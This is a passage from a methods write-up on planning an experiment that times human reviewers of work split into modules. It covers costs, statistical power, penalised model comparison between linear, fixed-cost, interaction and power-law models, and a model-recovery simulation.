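Under the fixed-cost model, one reviewer needs 32 + 44 + 68 + 116 + 212 = 472 minutes, or about 7.9 hours, to read all five lengths in one condition. Twenty-four reviewers need about 190 hours in total. Under the interaction model with dense links, one reviewer needs 9.7 hours and 24 reviewers need 233 hours.

The full design has four conditions, because the work can be linked or unlinked and correct or faulty. With 24 reviews of every kind of piece, it takes 96 reviewers and about 840 hours if everyone reads to the end, or about 670 if reviewers stop at the error in faulty pieces. Each person should get a mix of correct and faulty pieces, which doesn't change the total. At the $47 an hour implied by GDPval's figures, 840 hours would cost about $40,000, not including the cost of building the modules and timing people who do the tasks.

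Long reviews account for most of the cost. A sixteen-module review without links costs 6.6 times as much as a one-module review. According to List and colleagues, sample sizes should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per review, which here means about 2.6 short reviews for every long one. For comparing these two lengths, this split costs 16% less than equal numbers with the same precision.

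With 24 reviews per cell and a σ of 0.8, the researcher could confidently reject the linear model but would often fail to detect cross-checking. The correct, unlinked pieces would give the 20-minute start-up time a standard error of about 5 minutes. With the linked pieces included, the checking time per pair would have a standard error of 26 seconds, against an invented true value of 43 seconds. An 80% chance of detecting cross-checking would take about 67 reviews per cell, or 19 if σ is as low as in the Pac-Man experiment. It would be sensible to run a small pilot study to measure σ before paying for 840 hours.

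### Fitting the models and predicting a missing length

The researcher can fit all three models with one formula:

ln T = ln(a + bL + qP) + u + e

P is the number of linked pairs in the piece, q is the time to check one pair, u is an adjustment for the reviewer's speed, and e is the remaining scatter. Setting q to zero gives the fixed-cost model, and setting a to zero as well gives the linear model. The comparison should also include the power law, which replaces the first term on the right with ln k + β ln L.

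A model with more coefficients always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for each coefficient. Ton and Daffertshofer (2015), in *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling*, tested a power law against nine other curves using two criteria that apply such a penalty. They consider R² too insensitive for this purpose. They also warn that having few distinct sizes biases the choice towards models that are too simple. This experiment has five sizes, compared with their 99.

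How serious this is depends on what the researcher fits. For K coefficients and M data points, one of their criteria has a penalty of

2K + 2K(K + 1)/(M − K − 1)

If she reduces the data to five averages and counts only a, b and q as coefficients, the penalty is 3.3 for the linear model, 10 for the fixed-cost model and 30 for the interaction model, which then has almost no chance of being selected. If she fits the 240 individual reviews of correct pieces, the penalties are 2.0, 4.1 and 6.1, in the same order.

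The choice between the models also depends on what each assumes about scatter, as it did for the data on cities. Leitão and colleagues estimated their margins of error by refitting the model to 100 random samples of the cities, drawn with replacement. In a review experiment, the researcher should sample reviewers rather than individual reviews, because reviews by the same person are not independent.

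Predicting the time for a length that the model hasn't seen is a more direct test, and it resembles what a forecaster has to do. The researcher fits each model to the pieces of 1, 2, 4 and 8 modules and predicts the time for 16. The table shows the results for the invented values without noise. The interaction model uses one fit for both unlinked and linked pieces, and the other models use a separate fit for each.

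| Model fitted to 1–8 modules | No links (true time 212 minutes) | Dense links (true time 298 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 327 | 347 |
| Power law | 169 | 205 |
| Fixed-cost | 212 | 247 |
| Interaction | 212 | 298 |

The linear model overshoots because it includes start-up time in the time per module. The power law undershoots, as it did in the earlier extrapolation to 160 hours. In a real experiment with a σ of 0.8, the average of 24 reviews would have a standard error of about 16%. The linear model's error of 54% for unlinked pieces would be large enough to detect, but the fixed-cost model's error of 17% for linked ones would not.

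### A trial run on simulated data

All these calculations depend on guesses about a, q and σ, and several are approximations. A simulation tests the whole design at once, including the fitting procedure. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give a beginner's guide to relating models to data. The check that matters most here is called model recovery:

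1. Choose one of the models and plausible values for its coefficients.
2. Generate review times for the planned number of reviewers and pieces, with realistic noise.
3. Fit every model to the simulated data and record which one wins.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, then do the same for each of the other models.

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often each model is selected when each model generated the data. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of human decision-making, built one from 200 virtual participants per model. If the method always identifies the true model, every entry on the diagonal is 1.

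The choice of coefficients can make this test too easy. To keep the test conservative in an analysis of brain recordings, *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* used values at which the rival models made nearly the same predictions (correlations of about 0.94). A simulation for the review experiment should likewise include a 5-minute start-up and a checking time of only a few seconds per pair.

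A rough calculation suggests what the simulation would show. Suppose the interaction model is true with the invented values, and the researcher uses the Bayesian information criterion to choose between it and the fixed-cost model from 240 reviews of correct pieces. She would pick the right model only about 25% of the time if σ is 0.8, and about 80% of the time if σ is 0.42. Requiring a lead of 6 points, as Leitão and colleagues did, would lower that 80% to about 42%. If the fixed-cost model is true, she would wrongly find an interaction about 1% of the time. A win for the interaction model would therefore be fairly strong evidence for cross-checking, but a win for the fixed-cost model would be weak evidence against it.

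### A cheaper version

Experimenters often save money by running only some combinations of the conditions. List and colleagues note that this can identify the effect of each factor if the factors don't interact, but it can also make an interaction impossible to detect. Under the interaction model, links take longer to review in longer work, so a reduced design must keep at least the combinations that test this.

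Twelve people could each review four pieces: unlinked pieces of 1, 4 and 16 modules, and a linked piece of 16. All reviewers would have to finish each piece and list every error. This would take 10.2 hours per person and 122 hours in total, or about $5,700 at the same rate. If σ is 0.42, the estimated start-up time would have a standard error of about 4.5 minutes, and the study would have about a 50% chance of detecting the extra time spent on cross-checking.

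The smaller experiment can't do several of the tests. Because everyone has to finish, it can't show whether reviewers normally stop early. With links at only one length, it can't show whether the review time they add grows in proportion to length or to its square. Three lengths without links are just enough to reveal a bend in the curve, but leaving one out to test a prediction would leave two, which both the fixed-cost model and the power law fit perfectly. With 12 people instead of 24, the lowest possible margin of error for the average exponent rises from 0.12 to 0.17.

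The joining comparison takes even less work with one-hour tasks. At the noise level of the Pac-Man experiment, 51 reviews and about 31 hours would probably be enough to detect a 20-minute start-up. But the comparison would provide almost no information about cross-checking, which adds only 43 seconds when the two tasks are an hour long.
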